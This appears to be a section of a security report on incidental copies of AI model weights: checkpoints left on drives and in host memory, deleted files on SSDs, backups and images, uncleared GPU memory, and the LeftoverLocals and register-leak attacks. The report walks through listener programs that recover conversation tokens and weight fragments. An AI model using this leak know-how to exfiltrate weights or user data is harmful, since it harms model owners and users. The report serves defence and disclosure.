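Amazon's equivalent is part of SageMaker HyperPod, its service for large training clusters. AWS's *HyperPod managed tiered checkpointing* describes a background service that holds checkpoints in host memory and copies them to neighbouring machines. Customers can give it 20% to 100% of the cluster's memory, according to AWS's *Set up managed tiered checkpointing*. That page's sample code saves to memory every 10 training steps and to S3 every 50. An AWS engineering post, republished by HKU SPACE as *Accelerate your model training with managed tiered checkpointing on Amazon SageMaker HyperPod*, estimates checkpoint sizes of 521 GB for Llama 3 70B and about 5 TB for DeepSeek-R1. The largest cluster on which AWS tested the system had more than 15,000 GPUs.

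NVIDIA's local checkpointing can write to SSDs as well as RAM disks, according to NVIDIA's *Local Checkpointing*. Each GPU's process saves its own part of the checkpoint, and the software can copy that part to other processes. The default is two copies in total, according to NVIDIA's *Replication*. For each copy, the drive needs room for both the last complete checkpoint and the one in progress.

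The systems delete their local copies at different times:

| System | When it normally deletes a local copy | If the job dies first |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud | After every machine has saved a newer checkpoint and any backup in progress has finished | The copy stays in memory; the Replicator clears stale files when the next job starts |
| AWS | According to a retention policy that the customer sets | The setup guide gives no rule; the background service may well keep the copy |
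| NVIDIA | After a newer save succeeds | The last complete copy stays, perhaps with an unfinished one |

All three systems are designed to keep the copy after a failure, because a restarted job needs it. According to MaxText's guide, Google's local checkpoints persist even when Kubernetes deletes the job's pods. If no new job starts, an administrator can remove the RAM disks by deleting the configuration that created them. The engineering post's cleanup instructions for Amazon's system only cover uninstalling the Python library from the training environment. This probably doesn't clear the checkpoints, because a separate service holds them.

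Google's system never deletes the backups it writes to Cloud Storage, so customers have to arrange separate cleanup for these remote copies. The guide's suggested command would keep monthly and yearly backups indefinitely, and as printed it only lists what it would delete. According to AWS's *Announcing Managed Tiered Checkpointing for Amazon SageMaker HyperPod* (2025), customers can set retention rules for both memory and persistent storage.

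### When a planned copy becomes incidental

A staging copy is planned if the organisation has a record of where it is and what will delete it. It becomes incidental when it isn't deleted and nobody keeps track of it.

Local checkpointing code that NVIDIA (2024) published can easily leave old checkpoints on a machine's drives. Each process looks for old checkpoints only in a folder named after its session and its number in the job. If an engineer restarts the job under a new session name, the new processes use different folders and leave the old files in place. The same can happen when a restart assigns different process numbers to a machine. The code deletes each checkpoint when the next one is saved but has no cleanup step for the end of a run, so the final checkpoint stays on the drives unless someone removes it. That checkpoint is likely to be the most valuable of the run because it holds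 the finished or nearly finished weights.

Interrupted saves also leave files behind. NeMo AutoModel marks a checkpoint folder as "in progress" until the save is complete. If the job stops before then, a later run ignores the marked folder and replaces it on reaching the same training step. The later run can also remove the folder sooner if the user has limited the number of checkpoints to keep, but the default is to keep them all. If nobody resumes the run, the software neither replaces nor removes the folder.

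A folder marked "in progress" can hold a complete checkpoint. When AutoModel saves in the background, it removes the mark only at the next save or at an orderly shutdown, so the mark remains if the job dies after writing every file but before then. Someone who assumes that marked folders hold only fragments would overlook these complete copies.

When the operating system signals AutoModel to stop, the software by default saves another checkpoint so that the run can resume from that point. This is sensible for recovery, but it means that stopping a job gracefully can add a copy of the weights even when nobody intends to resume it.

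Some newer systems try to recover from failures without using saved checkpoints. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker HyperPod now supports checkpointless training* (2025) describes how a replacement machine gets the training state directly from healthy accelerators. This should result in fewer checkpoint files. However, when the faulty machine leaves the job, its drives still hold whatever was on them, and it may still be running with weights in memory.

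### How many partial copies exist at once?

Take the trillion-parameter model trained on 1,024 GPUs, with eight GPUs in each of 128 machines. By MaxText's rule of 12 bytes per parameter, a checkpoint takes 12 TB, or 11.7 GB per GPU. Suppose the job uses NVIDIA's system with two copies of each part, saves every ten minutes and needs one minute per save. The number of partial copies is:

**partial copies = GPUs × copies of each part × checkpoints kept**

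Between saves, the system keeps one checkpoint, so there are 1,024 × 2 × 1 = 2,048 partial copies. Each machine holds 16 of them, or about 188 GB, and the cluster holds 24 TB. During a save, the old and new checkpoints exist at the same time, which raises the totals to as many as 4,096 partial copies and 48 TB. With these timings, the higher count applies about a tenth of the time. A job that fails during a save could leave all 4,096 files behind, some of them incomplete.

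Saving twice as often would not change the number of partial copies between saves, because the software deletes each old checkpoint after the new one succeeds. Keeping the last five checkpoints would raise that number to 10,240.

Copying parts between machines also reduces the number of machines someone would need to collect a whole checkpoint. If the system pairs each machine with a neighbour, both machines hold the same 16 parts, which are about 1.6% of the full state. One machine from each pair would be enough, so 64 of the 128 machines together contain the full state.

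Replaced machines add to these totals. At the failure rate of Llama 3's training, a 90-day run on this cluster would have about 43 interruptions. If ten of these interruptions led the operator to replace a machine without clearing its drives, 160 partial copies would leave the cluster, though they would come from different versions of the model.

### Deleting a file does not erase it

NVIDIA's code removes old checkpoints with an ordinary delete command. The command removes the file's name and marks its space as reusable, but leaves the contents in place. Until new data overwrites them, recovery software may be able to read them by scanning the drive directly. The same applies to swap and to deleted core dumps.

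Overwriting a file on an SSD usually doesn't erase the old data right away, because the drive writes the new data to fresh cells and clears the old ones later. The operating system can send the drive a list of blocks it no longer needs, which makes ordinary recovery much harder once the drive acts on it. But the operating system can't easily check when the drive has cleared the cells.

A busy training job overwrites much of its own leftover data. In the worked example, each machine writes 188 GB every ten minutes, or about 27 TB a day. On a machine with 30 TB of drives, new checkpoints could overwrite most of the deleted ones within a few days, depending on where the file system and the drives put the data. After the job ends, data from the last few checkpoints can remain for as long as the machine is idle or runs jobs that write little.

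### How copies travel further

If a backup program covers a staging folder, it copies any weights there to another system, which may keep them for months. Deleting the local file later does not remove the weights from the backup or from an earlier snapshot of the drive.

Disk images can spread a copy of model weights to many machines. Engineers often set up one machine, save an image of its drive and start many others from that image. If the first machine had a model in its download cache, every new machine starts with the same files. An image that records the drive block by block can also include deleted files. Container images have a related problem because they are built in layers. If an engineer adds weights in one layer and deletes them in the next, the earlier layer still contains them, and anyone who downloads the image receives both layers.

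Model weights can leave a data center on failed drives. If one drive in a hundred failed each year, a cluster of 4,000 servers with eight drives each would have 320 failures annually. A broken drive may not respond to an erase command even though its memory chips still hold data, and the manufacturer may ask for its return under warranty. Some suppliers let customers keep failed drives for an extra fee. An operator that encrypts every drive from the start and keeps the keys elsewhere exposes little data by returning one.

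## Experiments on data left in GPU main memory

Each GPU's main memory holds a whole shard for as long as a job runs. The next program on that GPU may be able to read the shard, depending on what clears the memory and when.

The operating system clears host memory before another program receives it. *Vulnerable GPU Memory Management* (Zhou, Diao and colleagues, 2016) compared host and GPU memory and found no such guarantee for GPUs.

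One reason is that the GPU's driver, not the operating system, allocates GPU memory to programs. Di Pietro, Lombardi and Villani (2013), in *CUDA Leaks*, note that outsiders examine operating systems' protections closely but could not inspect NVIDIA's closed driver. Official documents did not specify what happened to GPU memory after a program released it. Di Pietro and colleagues suspected that manufacturers had put speed ahead of security, since clearing memory takes time. In their tests on buffers of 16 to 512 MB, the time added by clearing grew in proportion to buffer size.

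*CUDA drivers/Linux security hole* (gran, 2011), a message to a security mailing list, reported that an early NVIDIA driver for Linux gave programs pinned host memory without clearing it. This broke the guarantee that host memory is cleared before another program receives it. A simple test program could read large fragments of files that other users were reading or writing.

### Two processes on one GPU

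Di Pietro and colleagues tested a Tesla C2050, a card for scientific computing, and a GeForce GT 640, a consumer card. One process reserved four 64 KB blocks of GPU memory, filled two with known values, copied these into the other two and exited. A second, independent process then reserved four blocks of the same size, wrote no data of its own, and read exactly the values the first process had left in the last two.

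The second process recovered all the data only when it reserved the same amount of memory as the first had released. With other amounts, it recovered part of the data. It used ordinary CUDA functions and needed no administrator rights.

The 128 KB recovered in this test is about a millionth of the 125 GB on each GPU in the earlier example of a served trillion-parameter model. But the need to match sizes would be less of an obstacle at that scale, because a program that reserves nearly all of a GPU's memory must receive nearly all of the space that earlier programs used, though perhaps in a different order.

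The team also tried the attack on a published GPU encryption program, which repeatedly encrypted a 4 KB text while a second program searched newly reserved memory. The search found the whole text or part of the key in 30% of attempts on the GeForce and 12% on the Tesla. The encryption program kept its data in pinned host memory, but this gave no protection because CUDA copied the data to the GPU when that was faster.

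The second program could read only the data the previous one had left in memory when it ended. This protects intermediate results that a program later overwrites, but does little to protect the weights of a served model, which stay the same throughout the job.

The GeForce also had a more serious flaw. When a program needs more registers than the chip has, the GPU uses main memory for the rest. Di Pietro and colleagues found that a program could use this to read, but not change, parts of another program's memory while the other program was still using it. They thought the cause was probably a driver bug.

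### Making sense of raw memory

Data left in GPU memory has no labels showing where one piece ends and the next begins. Zhou and colleagues tried to recover images from this data on two AMD cards and an NVIDIA GTX 750. Neighbouring rows of an image are usually similar, so its pixel values roughly repeat with each row. The team worked out each image's width using a Fourier transform, a mathematical method for finding such repeating patterns.

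A test program loaded 29 photographs into GPU memory and exited without clearing them. The team recovered all 29, even after shrinking them to 64 by 48 pixels. In tests of ordinary software, Chrome, displaying a Gmail inbox, left 113 recoverable pieces of image, and an automatic filter picked out 31 that contained text or faces. Matlab, a program for scientific computing, left fragments of a picture that the team could reassemble.

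The Matlab test, on the NVIDIA card, most resembles an AI job because the program had loaded an array of numbers for calculation. The method for finding image widths would not work on weights, because neighbouring rows of a weight matrix are not usually similar. But the bytes within each block were still in their original order, which would help anyone trying to rebuild a model.

### From one virtual machine to the next

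Cloud providers often assign a whole GPU to one virtual machine at a time, which is called passthrough. The physical server stays on between customers, so the GPU keeps its power. When Zhou and colleagues repeated their test on an AMD card with two successive virtual machines, they recovered 25 of the 29 photographs completely and two partially. They believed other activity during the switch had overwritten the rest.

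Maurice, Neumann and colleagues, in *Confidentiality Issues on a GPU in a Virtualized Environment*, had reported similar leaks on NVIDIA cards in 2014. They wrote recognizable text to GPU memory, carried out one of five actions and then searched for the text. The results depended on ECC (error-correcting code), a feature that stores extra bits so that the GPU can repair memory errors:

| Action between writing and searching | ECC off | ECC on |
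|---|---|---|
| Switching to another user | Leak | Leak only if the driver stayed loaded |
| Restarting the operating system | Leak | No leak |
| Resetting the GPU | Leak | No leak |
| Replacing the virtual machine with a new one | Leak | No leak |
| Hard reboot | No leak | No leak |

The leak between virtual machines occurred with both Xen and KVM, two widely used programs for running them. With error correction (ECC) on, the driver apparently cleared the memory each time it loaded, because error correction has to start from known contents. Maurice and colleagues concluded that this protection was a side effect. The driver stopped clearing memory between users when an administrator turned on persistence mode, which keeps the driver loaded to save time.

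Amazon's GPU machines had ECC on and persistence mode off by default, which should have cleared the memory. But customers could turn ECC off, and when the researchers did so, they found leaks between users of the same virtual machine. They could not test for leaks between customers because they could not ensure they would get the same physical GPU twice. Amazon's security team told them it was already addressing the problem when preparing machines for new customers.

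A program that tries to erase its data from GPU memory may miss some of it. Maurice and colleagues wrote a program that reserved and overwrote as much GPU memory as it could. When they then read the whole memory directly, they found data that the program had not overwritten.

### When current NVIDIA drivers clear memory

NVIDIA has since published much of its Linux driver's source code. According to a comment in a copy from about 2023, on GPUs with the GK110 chip or later designs, the driver clears memory by default when a program releases it.

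That comment does not establish when the protection began. The Tesla card that Maurice and colleagues tested was apparently a K20, which has a GK110 chip, and Zhou and colleagues used a GTX 750, which has a later chip. Both cards leaked data, so the drivers of the time evidently did not clear memory as the comment describes. The driver version therefore matters as well as the hardware.

A slightly older copy of the clearing code from NVIDIA shows how the process works:

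1. When a program releases memory, the driver adds it to a queue for clearing.
2. The GPU's copy engines, which normally move data, overwrite the memory in the background.
3. The driver makes the memory available again once the overwriting has finished.
4. If a new request arrives before enough memory is ready, the driver can wait for more.

A normal exit or a crash should trigger the same process, because the driver then reclaims everything the program held. The old two-process experiment should therefore fail on a current NVIDIA GPU with default settings.

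A thread on NVIDIA's forum, *16GB cudaMalloc() on A10 (24GB) takes ~300-400ms after previous cudaFree*, provides some evidence for this from a data-centre card. A user found that reserving memory was slow just after releasing it, and participants attributed the delay to the memory being cleared. At that speed, clearing 288 GB would take five to seven seconds, and probably less on newer GPUs, which have faster memory.

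The user hoped for a setting to turn off memory clearing. NVIDIA's code has such a setting, so an operator relying on the default should check that nobody has changed it.

Clearing also depends on a working GPU and driver. If a hardware fault stops the copy engines, the driver can't use them to erase the memory. It might not clear that memory the next time it starts, because a comment in NVIDIA's code says the start-up clearing covers the region the driver reserves for itself. ECC may still cause all the memory to be cleared, as in the 2014 tests.

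*gpu*, a proposed change to Nova (a newer Linux driver for NVIDIA GPUs), clears GPU memory at start-up when the operator has enabled virtual GPUs. The stated reason is to keep the GPU's firmware from hanging, not to protect privacy.

CUDA's unified memory has its own driver layer, and NVIDIA's code for it keeps each GPU's freed pieces of memory on separate lists for quick reuse. Memory could therefore pass between processes without returning to the general pool. The code separates pieces that contain only zeros from the rest, presumably to clear the rest before reuse. A test of ordinary allocations alone would not check this path.

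Behavior can also differ on Windows. In *Memory cleared after cudaFree*, Matthias asked why a test program read back only zeros on Windows. A reply explained that Windows itself manages GPU memory under its usual graphics driver model and may clear it, but that programmers should not rely on the contents of memory they have released.

### Partitions, passthrough and confidential computing

NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature (MIG) divides one GPU into partitions, each with its own memory. NVIDIA's code gives each partition a separate process for clearing that memory. When a program exits, its memory should therefore be cleared before another program in the same partition receives it. When an administrator replaces partitions with new ones that have different boundaries, old data could remain in the new partitions if the driver hasn't finished clearing first. The code waits for unfinished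 work before shutting down a clearing process, but only up to a time limit.

With passthrough, the customer's virtual machine controls the GPU directly and runs its own driver, so the customer, not the cloud operator, chooses the driver version and settings. If the operator stops the virtual machine abruptly, that driver may not get to clear the GPU's memory. A careful operator would clear the memory before giving the GPU to the next customer, as Amazon apparently did in 2014, rather than rely on the previous customer's driver.

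Confidential computing makes clearing memory part of the security design. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a study of NVIDIA's version, lists model weights among the data that the system must protect and describes how it erases sensitive data before the GPU's next use. The researchers modified NVIDIA's drivers to observe how the drivers protected data and handled memory faults. This is better evidence than a product description, but the study did not test whether one customer could find another's leftover weights.

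Published tests of that kind on current data-centre GPUs are hard to find. The driver code makes a leak between ordinary processes unlikely on NVIDIA hardware. The risk with passthrough is less certain because it depends heavily on the cloud operator's procedures.

### AMD GPUs

The evidence on AMD GPUs is less reassuring. Cherepanov (2019) ran a small program on an AMD Vega card, changed it to calculate only one value and ran it again. The other values from the first run were still in memory. This was an informal test by one user on one card, so it does not show whether another user could have read those values.

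vuln.today's *CVE-2024-36353* describes a more recent flaw of the same kind, apparently in AMD products. GPU main memory is not sufficiently cleared, so a malicious process could read data left by another. The page rates the flaw medium severity, at 6.5 out of 10, and lists no patch. Operators of AMD accelerators should test whether their exact combination of card and driver clears memory, including after a crash.

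This flaw is separate from LeftoverLocals, which concerns the much smaller on-chip memory.

### Memory pools inside one process

A program can find old data in newly reserved GPU memory even when the driver clears everything correctly. AI frameworks such as PyTorch get large blocks of memory from the driver and divide them up themselves, because requesting memory from the driver for every array would be slow. When part of the program frees an array, the framework returns the space to its own pool and may give it to the next array without clearing it. The driver doesn't clear the space either, because the process still holds the block.

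A discussion of Numba, a tool for running Python code on GPUs, shows why tests can mislead. In *What are the initialised values of numba.cuda.device_array()?*, a user found that new GPU arrays contained zeros and asked whether programs could rely on this. Someone who replied recalled that the driver clears this memory to stop data leaking between users. That protection would not apply if the array came from a memory pool inside the process.

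Reusing memory within a process is normally not a security breach, because all the code in the process can already read it. Reuse becomes a breach if the process serves several customers and a bug lets one of them read uncleared memory.

*The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026) shows how long data can last in a running server, though it studied users' prompts in host memory rather than weights on the GPU. One test recovered prompts from 11 of 12 earlier users. Another recovered all 16 planted marker strings after two more requests. Once the server program ended, a search of the memory regions that had belonged to it found none, but that search would not necessarily have found copies elsewhere on the machine.

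For weights, pools matter most during fully sharded training, because layers gathered from other GPUs can stay in the pool until something overwrites them.

Ending the process normally removes these leftovers too, but some recovery systems aim to keep data in GPU memory for longer. *Characterization-Guided GPU Fault Resilience in NVIDIA MPS* (2026) explains that ordinary CUDA memory belongs to the process that reserved it, so a replacement process can't reuse it after a crash. Reloading the data can take tens of seconds, so the paper looks for ways to preserve it if the GPU still works.

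*Leto* (2026) proposes something similar for training, keeping the model's state in GPU or host memory outside the process that might fail. If such a system holds the memory after a crash, nothing triggers the driver to clear it. The state could then become an incidental copy, as checkpoints left in host memory can.

### Other accelerators

Other accelerators have their own drivers, so they may not share NVIDIA's defaults. As written in a change by the engineer Bharat Jauhari, the Linux driver for Habana Labs' AI accelerators clears their memory only if a particular setting is on. The change also appears to move the clearing from when a program reserves memory to when it releases it. This matters in data centres because these accelerators, like GPUs, have large memories that hold weights throughout a job.

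Phones and other small devices that run AI models outside data centres often have no separate GPU memory. Sorensen and Khlaaf note that an integrated GPU uses the CPU's main memory instead. The operating system can then clear the memory before reuse, provided the GPU driver requests it from the operating system in the usual way and doesn't keep its own pool. Such a device is also more likely to hold a complete model, though a much smaller one than a data-centre server would run.

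Many boards with FPGAs, chips whose circuits a customer can reconfigure, have separate memory that stays powered when the operator loads a new design. Loading the design does not by itself erase that memory, so the operator or the new design has to clear it.

### Data after a power cut

GPU main memory is a form of DRAM, which stores each bit as a small electric charge and has to refresh it many times a second. When the power goes off, the charge leaks away. Maurice and colleagues found no leftover data after a hard reboot in any of the setups they tested, including those where data had remained after all the other actions they tried.

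Memory chips can keep some data for seconds after losing power, and for longer if cooled first. Di Pietro and colleagues cite research in which "cold boot" attacks exploited this to recover encryption keys from ordinary computer memory. A search after a full restart, like the one by Maurice and colleagues, would miss data that lasted only a few seconds.

Such an attack requires physical access to the machine and quick work. It would also be harder on a data-centre GPU than on host memory, because the GPU's memory chips are sealed in the same package as its processor, while an attacker can often unplug host memory modules and move them to another computer.

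## LeftoverLocals and leaks from on-chip GPU memory

On some GPUs, an attacker with neither physical access nor special rights could run a program that read data the previous user's program had left in on-chip shared memory. Tyler Sorensen and Heidy Khlaaf of the security company Trail of Bits disclosed the flaw on 16 January 2024 as CVE-2023-4969. They called it LeftoverLocals, after "local memory", OpenCL's name for on-chip shared memory.

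On-chip memory is tiny, but the pieces of weights that pass through it add up. Sorensen and Khlaaf estimated that an attacker could collect about 80 MB of a language model's weights during one query. An attacker who listened for long enough might hope to collect the whole model.

### How the test worked

Sorensen and Khlaaf wrote a pair of programs, a writer in the role of the victim and a listener in the role of the attacker:

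1. The writer runs a short GPU program that fills all the on-chip shared memory with a known number, such as 123.
2. The GPU finishes that program and starts one from the listener.
3. The listener's GPU program reserves as much on-chip memory as it can, writes nothing to it, and copies whatever is there into GPU main memory.
4. The listener's CPU code searches the copy for 123.

Each program repeats its part many times. If the listener reliably finds the number, the GPU is leaking data from one program to the other.

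Planting a known number helps show whether the values the listener reads leaked from another program. On three devices with Arm GPUs, the listener found nonzero values but never the planted number. Arm reviewed the results and concluded that the values had not leaked from another program.

The listener's GPU code can be under ten lines long. The main difficulty in writing it was that the compiler could remove instructions that read memory before the program had written to it, because programs are not supposed to do this. Sorensen and Khlaaf found ways around this by trial and error.

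Sorensen and Khlaaf also observed the leak across boundaries that normally separate users on shared Linux servers, including between Docker containers.

### Which GPUs leaked

Sorensen and Khlaaf say they tested 11 devices from seven vendors, but their published lists include 14, eight of which leaked.

| Vendor | Test result | Vendor's position in early 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | Leaks on an iPhone 12 Pro, an iPad Air and an M2 MacBook Air | Fixed in A17 and M3 chips; a new test found the iPad apparently patched but the MacBook still leaking |
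| AMD | Leaks on two graphics cards and one processor with built-in graphics | Confirmed the flaw and was still considering remedies |
| Qualcomm | Leaks on two Android phones | Released a firmware patch for some devices |
| Imagination | No leak on the one phone tested | Released a fix in December 2023; Google had found leaks on other Imagination GPUs |
| Arm | No leak confirmed | Unaffected, according to Arm |
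| NVIDIA | No leak on a GeForce RTX 4070 | Unaffected, according to NVIDIA |
| Intel | No leak on a small desktop computer | No reply |

The leaks are stronger evidence than the tests that found none. Imagination's GPU showed no leak, but Google then found leaks in some of the company's other models. Results from a single gaming card are likewise weak evidence about NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs, and none of the 14 devices was a data-centre accelerator. The main evidence that those GPUs don't leak is NVIDIA's own statement. Sorensen and Khlaaf suggest that earlier research, such as Di Pietro and colleagues' 2013 discovery of leaks, may have made NVIDIA more careful.

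AMD's security bulletin on LeftoverLocals lists remedies for several of its Instinct data-centre accelerators, which it sells for AI and scientific computing.

### Listening to a language model

To show what an attacker could do with the leak, Sorensen and Khlaaf set up a victim chatting with WizardLM-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters. The model ran in llama.cpp, a popular open-source program for running language models, on an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT. That card has 84 compute units with 64 KB of on-chip shared memory each, or about 5.5 MB in total. The listener could copy all of this memory on each run.

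In the first of the attack's two stages, the attacker identified the model. The GPU code for multiplying large matrices keeps small blocks of them in on-chip memory. Sorensen and Khlaaf estimated that each layer left about 2.5 MB of weights and 2.5 MB of inputs there, for a total of about 80 MB of weights over the model's 33 or so layers. An attacker could compare these fragments with public models and download the one that matched. They assumed that this comparison would be straightforward.

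In the second stage, the attacker recovered the conversation. The model's last layer multiplies a large matrix of weights by a short list of numbers computed from the text so far, and the result determines the next token. According to slides from a 2024 talk by Sorensen and Khlaaf, the matrix has 32,001 rows and 4,096 columns, and the list has 4,096 numbers. At 32 bits per number, the matrix takes 524 MB, about 95 times the card's on-chip memory. The list takes 16 KB and fits in the memory of a single compute unit. The attacker therefore stole the list, took the matrix from the downloaded model and repeated the multiplication.

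The listener recognized the last layer by searching for a block of numbers of the right length with zeros on either side, which worked nearly every time. The stolen transcript was readable but had some errors. The listener missed a token if it ran too late and recorded one twice if it ran twice in a row. Some tokens were replaced by similar ones. For example, "Facebook" appeared where the model had written something else.

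For this demonstration, Sorensen and Khlaaf replaced the routine in the victim's copy of llama.cpp that multiplies a matrix by a list of numbers. The original routine kept partial results in on-chip memory, but not the list. The replacement keeps the list there, which is common practice in fast GPU code. They believe that a more complicated attack would work without the change. The change affects how easily an attacker could recover text, but not the estimate of 80 MB of weights, which comes from a different routine in a standard library.

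The listener also had to run alongside the victim, because every new GPU program can overwrite the on-chip memory. Someone who got the GPU after the victim finished would find, at most, what the last program left there. Data in uncleared GPU main memory can remain much longer and still be there when the next tenant gets the GPU.

### What share of the model is 80 MB?

The answer depends on how many bits each weight occupied in on-chip memory, which Sorensen and Khlaaf do not state. The model file used about 5 bits per weight, but software often expands compressed weights before multiplying them.

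| Assumed format | Weights in 80 MB | Share of 7 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 32 bits | 20 million | 0.3% |
| 16 bits | 40 million | 0.6% |
| 5 bits | 128 million | 1.8% |

The 80 MB figure also appears to be an estimate, not a measurement of the weights that the listener recovered. It is close to 33 layers times 2.5 MB, and the widely quoted total of 181 MB per query is likewise 33 times 5.5 MB. The slides give about 3 MB of weights per layer, which would make the total nearly 100 MB.

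The true amount could be lower or higher. Several compute units often work with the same tile of weights at the same time, so the 80 MB may include many duplicates. But a layer in this kind of model involves several matrix multiplications, and a listener that ran after each one could read several times as much. Even then, one query would expose only a small part of the model.

### Could repeated listening collect the rest?

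At 32 bits per weight, the whole model takes 28 GB, which is 350 times the amount exposed by one query. How quickly a listener could collect it depends on whether each query exposes different weights:

| Weights left by each query | Share collected after 350 queries | Queries needed for 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Always new ones | 100% | About 350 |
| A random selection | 63% | About 1,600 |
| Always the same ones | 0.3% | Impossible |

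A busy server can handle 1,600 queries quickly, so the number of queries would not protect a model by itself. Which weights remain in memory matters much more. Sorensen and Khlaaf did not report measuring this, but given how GPUs usually multiply matrices, a listener would probably see mostly the same weights repeatedly. No experiment has confirmed this.

Each group of GPU threads calculates one block of the result. It loads a tile of weights and a tile of inputs into on-chip memory, multiplies them, adds the product to a running total, and then overwrites them with the next pair. When the group finishes, only the last pair remains. Each query goes through the tiles in the same order, so the leftover weights always come from the same edge of the matrix. If the matrix has 4,096 columns and each tile covers 32 of them, that edge is the last 32 columns, which hold less than 1% of the matrix.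 More listening would fill in gaps in that strip but would not reach the other columns.

A library would expose more if it chose different tile sizes for prompts of different lengths, or divided the work so that different groups finished at different columns. Interrupting a program halfway through a multiplication would also leave different tiles. Sorensen and Khlaaf explain that GPUs generally let each program finish before starting the next, which makes such interruptions less likely. However, CERT/CC, which coordinated the disclosure, warns that an attacker can also read data from a GPU program that is still running.

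The workload probably matters too. When a server generates text for one user, it uses each weight only once per token, so it gains little by keeping weights in on-chip memory. Fast routines keep the list of inputs there instead, as the replacement routine did. The GPU uses each weight repeatedly when the model is reading a long prompt or serving many users at once, so the 80 MB estimate fits those cases better.

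### Leaks from registers

Registers, the small storage spaces that GPU threads use for their calculations, can leak too. In *Whispering Pixels*, Pustelnik, Sass and Seifert (2024) found leftover register data on GPUs from Apple, Qualcomm and NVIDIA, even though tests of NVIDIA's on-chip shared memory had found no leak. The NVIDIA card in the register tests was a GeForce RTX 2070, another consumer model.

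This attack takes more skill than LeftoverLocals. Compilers did not produce code that read leftover registers, so Pustelnik and colleagues had to edit GPU machine code by hand. They also had to run their program on the same part of the GPU right after the victim's. They could not choose where it ran, so they filled every part of the GPU with copies, which made success likely.

Leftover values leaked from the NVIDIA card at up to 4.4 gigabits per second, although much of this data was the contents of the screen. At that rate, 28 GB would leak in less than a minute, so speed would not be the main obstacle to stealing a model this way either.

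What leaked depended on the vendor:

- On Apple and Qualcomm GPUs, the attacker could read whatever the victim's program had left in the registers, including intermediate values.
- On the NVIDIA card, the attacker could read only values that the victim's program had written to memory.

This difference matters for weights because a GPU program that serves a model reads them but normally doesn't write them back, so the NVIDIA leak would mainly reveal inputs and results. Likely exceptions are training, which writes new weights at every step, and some serving software, which expands compressed weights and writes them to memory before using them.

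Pustelnik and colleagues also recovered text from GPT-2, an older open model from OpenAI. GPT-2 represents each combination of token and position as a list of 768 numbers, and there are about 51 million combinations. The researchers calculated all the lists in advance and searched them for the leaked fragments. They identified every token correctly, taking 22.5 seconds per token on a desktop computer. As with LeftoverLocals, the attacker needed a copy of the model beforehand.

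The researchers recovered data from the threads in each small group in order, but they couldn't tell how the GPU had distributed the groups. They solved this for images by matching overlapping edges, and for text by using the known model. An attacker collecting fragments of an unknown weight matrix would face the same problem without either of these aids.

### What the evidence means for secret models

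LeftoverLocals shows that GPUs from several vendors can fail to clear memory without the industry noticing. Sorensen and Khlaaf knew of no common security specification for sensitive data on GPUs and no portable set of tests for simple leaks. GPUs also do not log reads of leftover memory, so operators would struggle to notice an attack, and an operator whose hardware was vulnerable in 2023 has no good way to find out whether anyone used the flaw.

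The LeftoverLocals demonstration relied on the victim using a public model, so the attacker could download all the weights that the listener missed. If the model were secret, the attacker would have nothing to match the fragments against and would lack the output weights needed to turn the stolen list of numbers back into text. The demonstration therefore does not prove that an attacker can steal a whole proprietary model through on-chip memory.

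The attacker would also need to run programs on the same GPU as the model. According to Sorensen and Khlaaf's slides, AWS and Microsoft's Azure do not let customers share a GPU, and AMD and NVIDIA physically partition GPUs that serve several virtual machines. They add that cloud providers publish too little about their systems to rule out a leak. Other services do allow sharing. Pustelnik and colleagues cite Google's Kubernetes service, which can share one GPU among up to 48 tenants, though an operator might share it only among its own containers.

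A company that serves a large model normally gives it whole GPUs, so a stranger can't run a listener on them. An employee or an intruder with access to the machine still could. That person might find it easier to copy the weight files, but a listener could be useful if the operator has protected the files and GPU main memory well and neglected on-chip memory.

### From disclosure to AMD's remedy

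Trail of Bits reported LeftoverLocals to CERT/CC on 8 September 2023. CERT/CC first planned to publish on 11 December, but vendors asked for more time and ended up with 125 days to respond instead of the usual 90. NVIDIA stated on 29 September that its devices were unaffected. Apple did not reply until 13 January 2024, three days before publication.

AMD took much longer to provide a remedy for all its products. Its bulletin on the flaw, *GPU Memory Leaks*, describes a new operating mode that stops different processes from running on the GPU at the same time and clears registers between them. The mode is off by default, so an administrator has to turn it on as well as install the new driver.

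AMD expects the mode to slow down GPUs that several processes would otherwise share, and the slowdown grows with the number of processes. Clearing the registers adds a smaller delay. The slowdown should be small on a server that gives each GPU to one job, but such a server also needs the mode least.

AMD released the drivers in stages:

| Product | Driver with the new mode |
|---|---|
| Instinct MI300X | May 2024 for separation between virtual machines |
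| Instinct MI210 | 9 June 2025 for separation between virtual machines |
| Radeon RX 7000 series, including the card in the demonstration | 5 June 2025 for Windows |
| Radeon RX 5000 and 6000 series | 21 May 2025 for Linux; target of October 2025 for Windows |
| Radeon RX Vega series | Target of October 2025 for Windows |

The Windows driver for the card in the demonstration arrived almost 17 months after the disclosure. Data-centre customers using the MI300X got a fix much sooner, at least for leaks between virtual machines. To guard against leaks within one machine, AMD tells MI300X users to install version 6.2.4 of ROCm, its software for GPU computing, and MI210 and MI250 users to install version 6.3.1.

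Linux distributions were also slow to close the issue. As of July 2024, Ubuntu's *CVE-2023-4969* (2024) listed the firmware package in seven releases as vulnerable, with the fix deferred. Red Hat's tracking entry, *CVE-2023-4969 hw* (2023), still had the status "new" in September 2025. These labels don't prove that a particular machine still leaks, because its owner may have installed AMD's driver separately.

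### Why clearing in a separate step leaves a gap

GPU makers can close the leak by clearing on-chip memory before another user's program starts, but the timing has to be right. Mesa, a set of open-source graphics drivers, already cleared this memory on AMD GPUs after each computing job, yet two of the AMD GPUs tested leaked even with Mesa.

Mesa cleared the memory with a separate GPU program. GPU programs wait in a queue, so a listener that entered the queue between the victim's program and the clearing program could read the data first. Sorensen and Khlaaf concluded that the GPU must treat the computation and the clearing as a single step that no other program can interrupt.

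AMD's new mode deals with this by restricting access to the GPU. The Linux kernel documentation's *AMDGPU Process Isolation* explains that the driver gives processes access one at a time and runs a "cleaner shader" between them. This small GPU program clears on-chip shared memory and general-purpose registers. According to Phoronix's *AMD Implementing Process Isolation Support For Their GPU/Accelerator Driver*, the GPU's own firmware runs the cleaner, and AMD's first patches supported Instinct accelerators. Since another process has to wait for the cleaner to finish, a listener should no longer be able to read leftover data before it is cleared.

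An administrator can turn the mode on for the whole GPU or, on some models, for individual partitions. Someone checking a machine therefore has to look at each partition's setting.

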